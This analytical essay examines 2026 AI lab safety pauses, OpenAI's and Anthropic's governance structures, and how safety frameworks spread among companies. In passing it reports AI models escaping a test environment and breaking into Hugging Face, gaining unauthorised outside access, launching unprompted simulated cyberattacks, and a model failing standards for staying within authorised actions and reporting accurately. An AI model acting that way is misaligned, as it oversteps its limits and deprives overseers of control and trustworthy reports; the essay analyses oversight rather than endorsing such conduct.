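OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP, the *Preparedness Framework*, was soon tested. First published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, it defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

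A model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it had nearly finished. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

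On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its own research systems, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many of its uses of Astra.

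Anthropic, by contrast, had publicly maintained days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. But around the start of September it revealed that it had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The two statements could be compatible if the company stopped to put those safeguards in place. Exact dates would show whether it was already pausing when it argued that a pause was unnecessary.

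The table lists the main slowdowns, counting separate parts of each company's work separately.

| Company and work affected | Length | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August; varied by task | Released Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Apparently over by 18 August |
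| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August | No restart date reported |
| Anthropic: training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Apparently over when disclosed, around 1 September |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in late September | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic: early training of its next model | Six weeks | Moved from November to January |
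| Anthropic: general release of new advanced models | Announced on 30 November | No end date reported |

Astra's delay was short, with OpenAI releasing the model 27 days after announcing the restrictions. *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The framework allows a company to continue once it has adequate safeguards, so the release did not break it, but OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were adequate. The exact length of the delay depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have released the model, so the 27 days do not measure it.

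Cancelling GPT-6.1 was probably more painful, since OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where developers had expected major news. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had not quite met the company's standard for staying within what users had authorised and telling them accurately what it had done.

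On 30 November, Anthropic announced delays to both release and training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security projects and set up computers that better protect its model weights. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to any particular danger.

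In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but kept the option to do so. In April, version 3.1 of the RSP stated more clearly that the company could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. By December, Anthropic had slowed down at least twice.

Karnofsky's forecast was reasonably accurate, though OpenAI's conduct counts somewhat against it. OpenAI slowed work on a leading model and cited its framework as the reason. But it released the model within a month, and Karnofsky had not defined "a significant amount", so both he and his critics can cite the case as support.

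He had also expected that if Anthropic paused alone to raise an alarm, it would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. OpenAI's pause was smaller and followed a well-known incident, so it isn't a fair test of that prediction. Still, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign, and OpenAI's closest rival soon revealed a pause of its own.

### What happened to OpenAI's framework

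OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when the framework bound the company most tightly. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about complying with Californian and European law, still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. The decision to change it came on 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI announced the restrictions on Astra. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the framework no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building.

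This resembles what happened to the RSP, but OpenAI was adding requirements at the time. Its new monitoring inspects a model's internal activity at every step and alerts staff if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about a fifth to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company that only wanted to escape its own rules would have had little reason to use that much computing power on monitoring, although OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent another embarrassing incident.

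*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denied. Outsiders could check this fairly easily if OpenAI published how many people assess catastrophic risks and whom they report to.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December. It released Astra in September under the old thresholds. On 18 November it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. The company had also begun to use safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

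These reviews may be stricter than the old framework because they apply at every stage, not just when a model reaches a threshold. But the November description leaves the company some discretion, since it says decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the old framework and recommends safeguards for each model. Until OpenAI publishes the new text, outsiders can't tell whether that review is optional or the wording is just imprecise.

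OpenAI has begun to make an argument like Anthropic's. As InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models despite the competitive disadvantage, and without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposed that all companies be required to show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed level of ability. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this requirement.

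### Why the companies slowed down

Several possible causes coincided. In July, both companies disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development. The federal government was introducing a voluntary review of new models, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

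The restrictions on Astra are the strongest evidence that the written threshold affected what OpenAI did. OpenAI announced them within a day of deciding that the model might be Critical, and they applied during development, as the framework required. Astra had not taken part in the July incident. Many companies would restrict a model that could break into well-protected systems even without a written rule, but the rule probably made OpenAI act sooner, before it was sure what Astra could do.

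The other pauses are harder to attribute to the threshold. Immediately after the July incident, before reaching any conclusion about Astra, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. Anthropic paused its training that summer even though it had dropped its pause commitment and version 3.0 of its policy had no cybersecurity threshold. So a company did not need a written threshold to slow down, at least after a serious incident.

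The July incidents fit the timing of all the summer pauses, and both companies cited them. They are a weaker explanation for what Anthropic did in November, which the company described as unrelated to any incident. They also cannot have prompted its decision to move about 150 product engineers to security work, because that move began in April.

Staff pressure is a plausible reason for the pause, but it is hard to separate from the incidents, which prompted the letter. Several senior people working on safety or ethics had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, managers may have acted as much to keep the researchers they needed to build models as to respond to the danger. But the letter asked for an industry-wide mechanism, so the signatories did not necessarily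 want their own company to stop alone.

Government review might have mattered more for GPT-6.1. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model went wrong more often than its predecessors and more often launched simulated cyberattacks without being asked. If OpenAI received those results before it cancelled the release, they may have influenced the decision, though Jain's explanation referred to the company's own standards.

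The planned share sales could have given the companies reasons both for and against delaying a release. A delay costs revenue and may send customers to a competitor, but another break-in just before a sale could be much worse. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before it announced its latest pause, so a wish to reassure buyers before the sale can't explain the announcement. Anthropic could still have aimed it at the new shareholders. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news.

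The most likely explanation for the summer is that the incidents made both companies willing to slow down, while OpenAI's framework helped determine what it stopped and when. Several records would test this:

- The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on Astra, with dates. If the group listed the work to stop because of the Critical threshold, and managers then stopped that work, the framework had an effect of its own. If managers had already chosen the same restrictions in July, it added little.
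- A list of paused work at both companies. If they stopped every model that used the faulty test systems, whatever its abilities, this would point to the incidents. If they stopped only models near a threshold, it would point to the written rules.
- The dates on which government testers delivered their results, set beside the dates on which managers changed their release plans.
- Resignation letters and notes of staff meetings from late July and August, especially any in which managers promised a pause in order to keep people.
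- The date on which Anthropic decided to delay its next model. If it decided before its shares began trading, the wishes of its new shareholders are a less likely explanation.

Future cases could be more informative than any of these records. If a company stops work on a model because it has reached a Critical threshold, and does so in a month without a scandal, a planned share sale or a staff revolt, the written rule will be the best explanation. Anthropic will face a simpler test in January 2027, when it plans to resume the early training it postponed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has also promised to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by the middle of that month, or explain why it has not.

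## Do boards, trusts and nonprofit control change decisions?

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026 because their managers chose to. Boards, trusts and nonprofit control are meant for cases where managers want to go ahead and someone else thinks they shouldn't. These structures have an effect only if they change a decision.

To change a decision, directors or trustees need formal power over it, such as the right to block a release or dismiss the chief executive. They also have to be willing to use that power against managers whom they rely on for information and may like. Finally, their decision has to stand after staff and investors react. Formal power is written into a company's legal documents, but the other two conditions can usually be observed only in a crisis, such as OpenAI's in 2023.

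### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in late 2015. Four years later it created a for-profit arm to attract investors and pay for computing power, according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). The nonprofit's board controlled this arm, and OpenAI capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

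On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being consistently candid with it. Most employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. OpenAI reinstated him after five days. Several directors who had opposed him left (Los Angeles Times, *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition*, 2025).

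OpenAI's board had the formal power and was willing to use it, but its decision was reversed. Microsoft had enough computers to put OpenAI's researchers back to work within weeks, so the directors risked being left in control of a company with almost no staff. They had also given the staff very little explanation. A board with a documented complaint and a successor ready might have held out, so we can't tell from this one case how much of the failure was due to a weak structure and how much to the directors' mistakes.

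The dismissal is also an imperfect test of whether nonprofit control makes AI safer, because the board's complaint was about honesty rather than a particular model. But directors can't judge a model if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

### What the nonprofit's legal status changed

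In December 2024 OpenAI said it was considering a structure in which the nonprofit would own part of a public benefit corporation but no longer control it. The cap on profits made fundraising harder. OpenAI also soon faced a deadline, because under a $40 billion funding round completed in March 2025, the lead investor, SoftBank, could reduce its investment if OpenAI had not changed its structure by the end of the year.

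The founding documents of OpenAI's nonprofit hindered the conversion because they irrevocably dedicated its assets to a charitable purpose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a duty to protect such assets, and on 6 December 2024 his office wrote to OpenAI to ask how it planned to transfer them. Meta urged Bonta to stop the conversion, and Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, tried to block it in court. In April 2025 more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta to halt it. The following month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

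This is the best evidence that OpenAI's structure has changed a decision. An ordinary company could have rearranged its shares without having to convince either official that it was protecting a charity. Charitable status worked where the board had failed, probably because employees can't overrule an attorney general by threatening to resign. But the decision was about who controls OpenAI, and the nonprofit's control makes AI safer only if it later changes how the company builds, tests or releases models.

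OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on profits, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the company. The attorneys general let this go ahead on conditions that included the following:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' returns.
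- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, although he may attend the company's board meetings.

The second condition is unusually strong, because directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its mission against shareholders' interests. The first provided less independent oversight than it seems to, because the Foundation's board, which could overrule the company's board, had the same members apart from Kolter when the new structure took effect.

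It is harder to find out what the committee has done with its power. OpenAI's head of safety systems cited the company's own standard to explain the cancellation of GPT-6.1. The conditions would deserve some of the credit if Kolter's committee had already told managers it would block the release, but showing this would require dated minutes.

The conditions did not prevent the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A committee that mainly reviews models before release might never have seen the plan for that test. If so, the committee lacked the formal power or information to act, and more courageous members would not have fixed that.

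### California's lawsuit

California attorney general Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. He had signed the binding agreement that required a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Two months before the attack, civic groups had asked him to reopen the agreement. They argued that the trial of Musk's lawsuit was revealing new evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission for profit (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

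Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two legal claims: that OpenAI broke consumer protection law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that its testing is a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

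OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The lawsuit is weaker evidence about the effect of nonprofit control than the earlier negotiations were. Both claims rest on consumer and nuisance laws that apply to any business in California, so Bonta could have brought them even if OpenAI had never been a nonprofit. If a judge orders OpenAI to test its models differently, those laws will have caused the change. The 2025 agreement may have helped Bonta get information early, since he said his office had been involved with the incident from the start.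 But in October he also served OpenAI with a subpoena, as he could have done with an ordinary company.

The lawsuit gives some reason to doubt the 2025 conditions, because the state is suing the Foundation, which was supposed to restrain OpenAI, as well as the company itself.

The financial penalties could be trivial. The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the Foundation and the company would each owe $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement. The orders the state seeks on testing, and its demand that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, probably matter more than the penalties.

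### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has never had a public fight with the company's managers, so the evidence about it comes mostly from legal documents. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says they select board members and advise the company on the benefits and risks of AI.

Anthropic described the Trust's current powers in its filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explain the five classes of stock.

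| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and also the founders | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few matters only |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the directors the Trust does not choose |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
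| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

The Trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. If he wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was dangerous, they would first have to hear about it, then persuade their elected directors to oppose him. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who would vote to stop the release or dismiss Amodei. These steps take time, and a company can release a finished model in a day.

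A body with the right to appoint most of a board also does not always have a majority of the sitting directors. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who held the seven board seats shortly before the share sale. The common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but its fourth seat was empty, so it had chosen only half of the six sitting directors.

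When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that the Trust's directors now made up a majority of the board. But another of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and in early October the Trust had still not replaced him. His departure ended the Trust's majority, leaving three directors on each side. Amodei, the chief executive, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so for more than four months he could have outvoted all of the Trust's directors if his sister and Razavi had sided with him. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat, though good directors are hard to find.

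The Trust came closest to being tested in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, the board had to approve changes in consultation with the Trust, so the trustees had an opportunity to object before version 3.0 took effect. The consultation was private, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed with the change, opposed it and lost, or obtained some of the new public reporting in exchange. Outsiders know of no other decision that depended on the Trust.

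Some doubt that the trustees would recognise a dangerous decision. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Bernanke has more experience than most safety researchers of making unpopular decisions in an emergency. But trustees without a technical background depend more on whoever explains the test results to them.

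### Who can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. This worried critics, because a few big investors might have held enough shares to reach the threshold. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation, which requires the Trust's consent to convert its special share into ordinary stock. The override is therefore presumably in the trust agreement. That agreement was still unpublished in early October, and so was a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors the Trust can choose.

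The filing for the share sale suggests that outside investors are no longer the main threat. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they will generally be unable to affect any shareholder vote and that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A shareholder who bought after reading this would struggle to argue later that a costly delay was a surprise.

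The founders are in a much stronger position. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them overrule the Trust if the employees join them. That would fit with the Class E shares, which have no economic value and give employees a vote on only a few matters. If he is right, Anthropic has created a formal procedure for something like the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, where staff had to threaten to quit to defeat their board. Anthropic's staff could instead vote with the founders against the Trust.

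This could be a sensible protection against trustees who behave erratically. But it also means the Trust may lose when it matters most, which is when nearly everyone inside the company wants to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. If the founders or most of the staff agree with the trustees, the Trust is more likely to prevail but less needed, because managers would have trouble releasing the model anyway.

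The seven founders decide by majority how to vote their single share. If they can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. Control will shift if enough founders leave, because the share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. For now, Anthropic's structure protects the founders from investors much more securely than it limits the founders' own power.

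### The argument from incentives

Sceptics think charters get too much attention because a company's need for money, computers and researchers predicts its conduct better than its legal form does. Training leading models costs so much that only investors expecting large profits will pay for it. A board that threatens those profits can drive investors away, and researchers can move to another company that has the computers they need, as OpenAI's staff nearly did. Sceptics therefore expect a safety structure to last only while it does little harm to the business.

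In a 2025 message to staff about raising money from Gulf states, Amodei acknowledged that the prospect of further investment could give those investors some soft power over Anthropic. He proposed taking what money the company could get without conditions and holding firm if the investors asked for any. Sceptics reply that a company that needs another round of funding would find it hard to refuse.

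Anthropic's share sale has reduced that pressure but not removed it. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. The founders no longer have to fear being outvoted, but they still need customers to pay for most of that computing power, so a long pause would threaten the company even if every shareholder supported the pause.

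OpenAI's history partly fits the sceptics' view. They could have predicted that the board would lose in 2023 and that investors would get rid of the cap on profits. They would have had more trouble predicting that the nonprofit would keep control in 2025, when SoftBank's money depended on a new structure. But OpenAI satisfied its investors in the end, and a sceptic can argue that the investors gave up nothing they cared about.

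Google DeepMind offers a rough comparison because it is part of a large public company and has no independent trust or controlling nonprofit. It received the same C as OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, so nonprofit control gave OpenAI no visible advantage there. Incentives may also help explain the equal grades. Google earns most of its money from other products, and the value of DeepMind employees' shares depends less on the next model, so they may feel less pressure to rush.

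xAI is harder for the sceptics to explain. It sells similar models in the same market as OpenAI and Anthropic and also needs enormous amounts of computing power, but it got an F. If market position determined conduct, the three companies should behave more alike. xAI began as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status in 2024 without announcing it. In April 2025 the Los Angeles Times still listed it as one. A legal form that a company can drop without a major newspaper noticing probably wasn't restraining it much. The difference between xAI and the others may instead come from the people in charge, whom neither charters nor incentives fully explain.

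The argument from incentives is also hard to disprove, because a sceptic can attribute a risky release to the desire for revenue and a delay to fear of a scandal. The sceptic could make it testable by predicting, for example, that no company will delay a model by more than three months unless all its main rivals do too.

### Why a working structure may leave few traces

Defenders of boards and trusts can reply that the good ones rarely have to act. A chief executive who expects the board to reject a dangerous launch won't propose it, and outsiders won't hear about it. If so, the lack of a known decision that Anthropic's Trust changed isn't evidence that the Trust is useless.

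A board's record of refusals can be misleading, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chief executive considers 100 risky launches over ten years, and the board rejects a fixed share $r$ of those proposed to it. The chief executive knows this and drops the same share of the 100 before proposing the rest. The board then records $100\,r(1-r)$ refusals.

| Share the board rejects | Launches proposed | Refusals on record | Risky launches that go ahead | Risky launches prevented |
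|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 | 19 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Counting a board's refusals is a poor way to judge its effect, because a board can also deter staff from proposing risky launches. Suppose staff consider 100 risky launches and drop the same share of them that the board would reject. With a board that rejects 10% of proposals, staff drop 10 launches and the board refuses nine of the other 90, which prevents 19 and lets 81 through. With a board that rejects 90%, staff drop 90 and the board refuses nine of the other 10, which prevents 99 and lets one through. Both boards record nine refusals, so evaluators also need to count the risky launches each one approved. The same count is needed for a board with no refusals, which may have deterred every risky launch or approved them all.

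Anthropic's staff hesitated to weaken the filters against weapons misuse because the company would have had to explain the change in public. This example doesn't show that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar effect.

Deterrence also requires managers to believe that the directors would act and win. OpenAI's managers saw a board try and fail in 2023. Future directors saw it too, and may now fear challenging the managers more than the managers fear the board. The 2025 conditions could help by giving directors a legal duty to cite and two attorneys general to call. At Anthropic, managers know that the founders may be able to overrule the Trust with the employees' help. A rational chief executive would therefore worry about the Trust mainly when he also expected to lose the employees' support.

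### Signs of a structure that works

A board's successes can be invisible, so outsiders should look for the conditions that make its power credible. The first is information that does not come through the chief executive, which Toner's board lacked when ChatGPT came out. Directors are better informed if they have their own technical staff, can commission tests, and get outside evaluators' results at the same time as managers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They would help the Trust most if they could report to the trustees without a manager's permission.

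A board's refusals are useful evidence if the company also records what managers proposed. A company could publish, a year later and without commercial details, how many releases and risky experiments went to the board, how many the directors approved, and how many they delayed or changed. If the directors approved fifty proposals and refused none, managers may have brought only safe ones. Outsiders could check this by counting how many of the approved models later caused serious incidents. The same record would be a good test of the board committees that companies promised in the White House Accord.

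Outsiders can much more easily check whether trustees fill empty board seats. If trustees leave the seats that would give them a majority vacant for months, either they have been unlucky in their search or they don't expect to need the majority. Outsiders can also ask whether new directors have ever opposed a chief executive elsewhere, and whether they have another career to return to if they lose a dispute with this one.

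The most informative sign is probably what happens to directors after a conflict. The next chief executive has reason to take directors seriously if they block a launch and are still on the board a year later. But if they leave within a week, as most of Altman's opponents did, their successors will conclude that opposing the chief executive can end their time on the board. Directors resign for many reasons, and Kreps's resignation apparently had nothing to do with a dispute. But because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, American securities rules require it to disclose within four business days when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. The rule does not cover the trustees, so one could resign in protest without Anthropic having to explain why.

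## Do pledges raise or lower rivals' standards?

A company's board has no power over competitors, but the company's pledge may still affect them. Rivals may copy the pledge to avoid looking careless, or they may get ahead while the company spends time and money on safeguards. If the company later abandons its pledge, rivals that copied it may abandon theirs too.

### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic credits the RSP with prompting OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with such a framework. The dates suggest that Anthropic's example was only one of several causes.

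| Published | Companies | What may have prompted them |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | METR's proposal earlier that year |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The RSP, METR's proposal, the White House commitments |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The two earlier frameworks, and the Seoul pledge four days later |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic | The Seoul pledge, which Naver had just signed |
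| Early 2025, mostly February | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), NVIDIA | The Seoul deadline in February |

Seven of the eleven companies published around the Seoul deadline, nearly a year and a half after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If they had just been imitating Anthropic, they would probably have published at more scattered times.

Companies that never joined the Seoul commitments offer a rough comparison. All twelve companies with frameworks eventually joined, whereas Alibaba and DeepSeek neither joined nor published a framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute reports that both signed a set of safety commitments from a Chinese research institute, so they were not against pledges in general. Some of the difference may be due to which companies chose to sign, because a company already planning a framework lost little by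 promising one. But the deadline at least seems to have determined when most companies published their frameworks.

The Seoul pledge can't explain OpenAI's framework, which came five months earlier. Google DeepMind published its framework only four days before the pledge, so it presumably knew what Google was about to sign.

Anthropic's influence is also hard to separate from that of METR, whose proposal came first. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to produce much the same kind of document that METR had proposed. Anthropic may have helped mainly by showing governments that a leading company would accept one. If so, the frameworks of early 2025 are partly an indirect effect of the RSP. Notes from the talks before the summit could settle this, especially if they show that officials used the RSP as a model.

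The expectation of new laws is a weaker explanation for the first versions. No American or European rule required a framework in February 2025, although the EU was already drafting its code of practice. It better explains the later revisions, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published new versions in April 2026, as compliance deadlines approached in both the US and Europe.

### Signs of copying

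The frameworks sometimes show that one company had read another's. In footnotes to its April 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its internal reports paralleled ones in Anthropic's updated RSP, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Both OpenAI and Meta ask, for example, whether a harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in that way without advanced AI. Meta had published its framework only ten weeks earlier, so a leading company was also borrowing from one that had started later.

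Naver doesn't acknowledge outside influence in the same way, but its testing schedule resembles the one in Anthropic's first RSP. Naver promises new tests every three months, or when a model's performance increases sixfold. Anthropic required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies had barely any testing schedule, so Naver probably didn't arrive at such a similar rule independently.

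The two reports that OpenAI mentioned show one company putting another's written idea into practice. One describes what a model can do, and the other whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI added both to its framework in April 2025 and used them that August for GPT-5. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that a version of the model had reached the High threshold, and outside testers tried to get past the safeguards.

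This is good evidence that the RSP influenced OpenAI, but the effect may have been modest. In its announcement, OpenAI said the capabilities report was a new name for its existing "Preparedness Scorecard". The safeguards report was the more substantial addition, but OpenAI might have written one without Anthropic's example, since it expected its next models to need much stronger protection.

### Which safeguards spread

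A company can copy a heading from a rival's framework without doing the work it describes. The table compares METR's count of frameworks that include each element with the grades Stelling and colleagues gave for how well companies described it.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Grades for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse after release | 12 of 12 | 10% to 40% |
| Security for model weights | 11 of 12 | 0% to 74% |
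| A schedule for testing | 9 of 12 | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | None above 50% |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 of 12 | OpenAI at 90%, five companies at 0% |

METR counted xAI among the companies that cover the security of model weights, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for its security measures because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon, which also covers the topic, got 74% for nearly three pages that name the encryption standards it uses and give an outsider much more to check.

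The Future of Life Institute's grades for risk assessment are better evidence of practice, because the reviewers looked at tests the companies had run. In summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The four companies without a framework all failed. Companies with a framework therefore seem to do more testing, although companies that already take testing seriously are also more likely to write a framework.

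Some safety practices have spread much further than others. All three leading companies test versions of their models that don't refuse dangerous requests, work with outside testers, and reward people who report flaws. But no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Such trials are slow and expensive, and an independent reviewer may reach a conclusion that delays a launch.

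### Who weakened their pledges first

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. Some of them cited competitors. The main changes came in this order:

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
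| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | May lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its commitment to pause |
| By 3 June 2026 | Meta and Google DeepMind | Have weakened or voided their pause pledges; both had published new frameworks in April |

Anthropic adopted a broad clause about rivals first, and OpenAI followed six months later. OpenAI had clearly read a version of the RSP that contained the clause, because its footnote about the safeguards report cites the updated policy. It may have taken both a useful procedure and a way out of its commitments from that policy. It could also have come up with the clause on its own, since any company that fears losing to a careless competitor has a reason to want one.

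OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's was. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Critics objected to the short version in OpenAI's announcement, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025).

The last condition stops two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, because neither may go below the other. But OpenAI could still lower its safeguards to just above those of a single reckless developer. OpenAI loosened its pledge in April 2025 but did not abandon it, because its framework still required it to halt development of a model with Critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

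By mid-March 2026, Williams and Freund had published their concern that rivals would use RSP 3.0 as an excuse to promise less without becoming more transparent. Meta and Google DeepMind have since released new frameworks, so this concern can now be tested.

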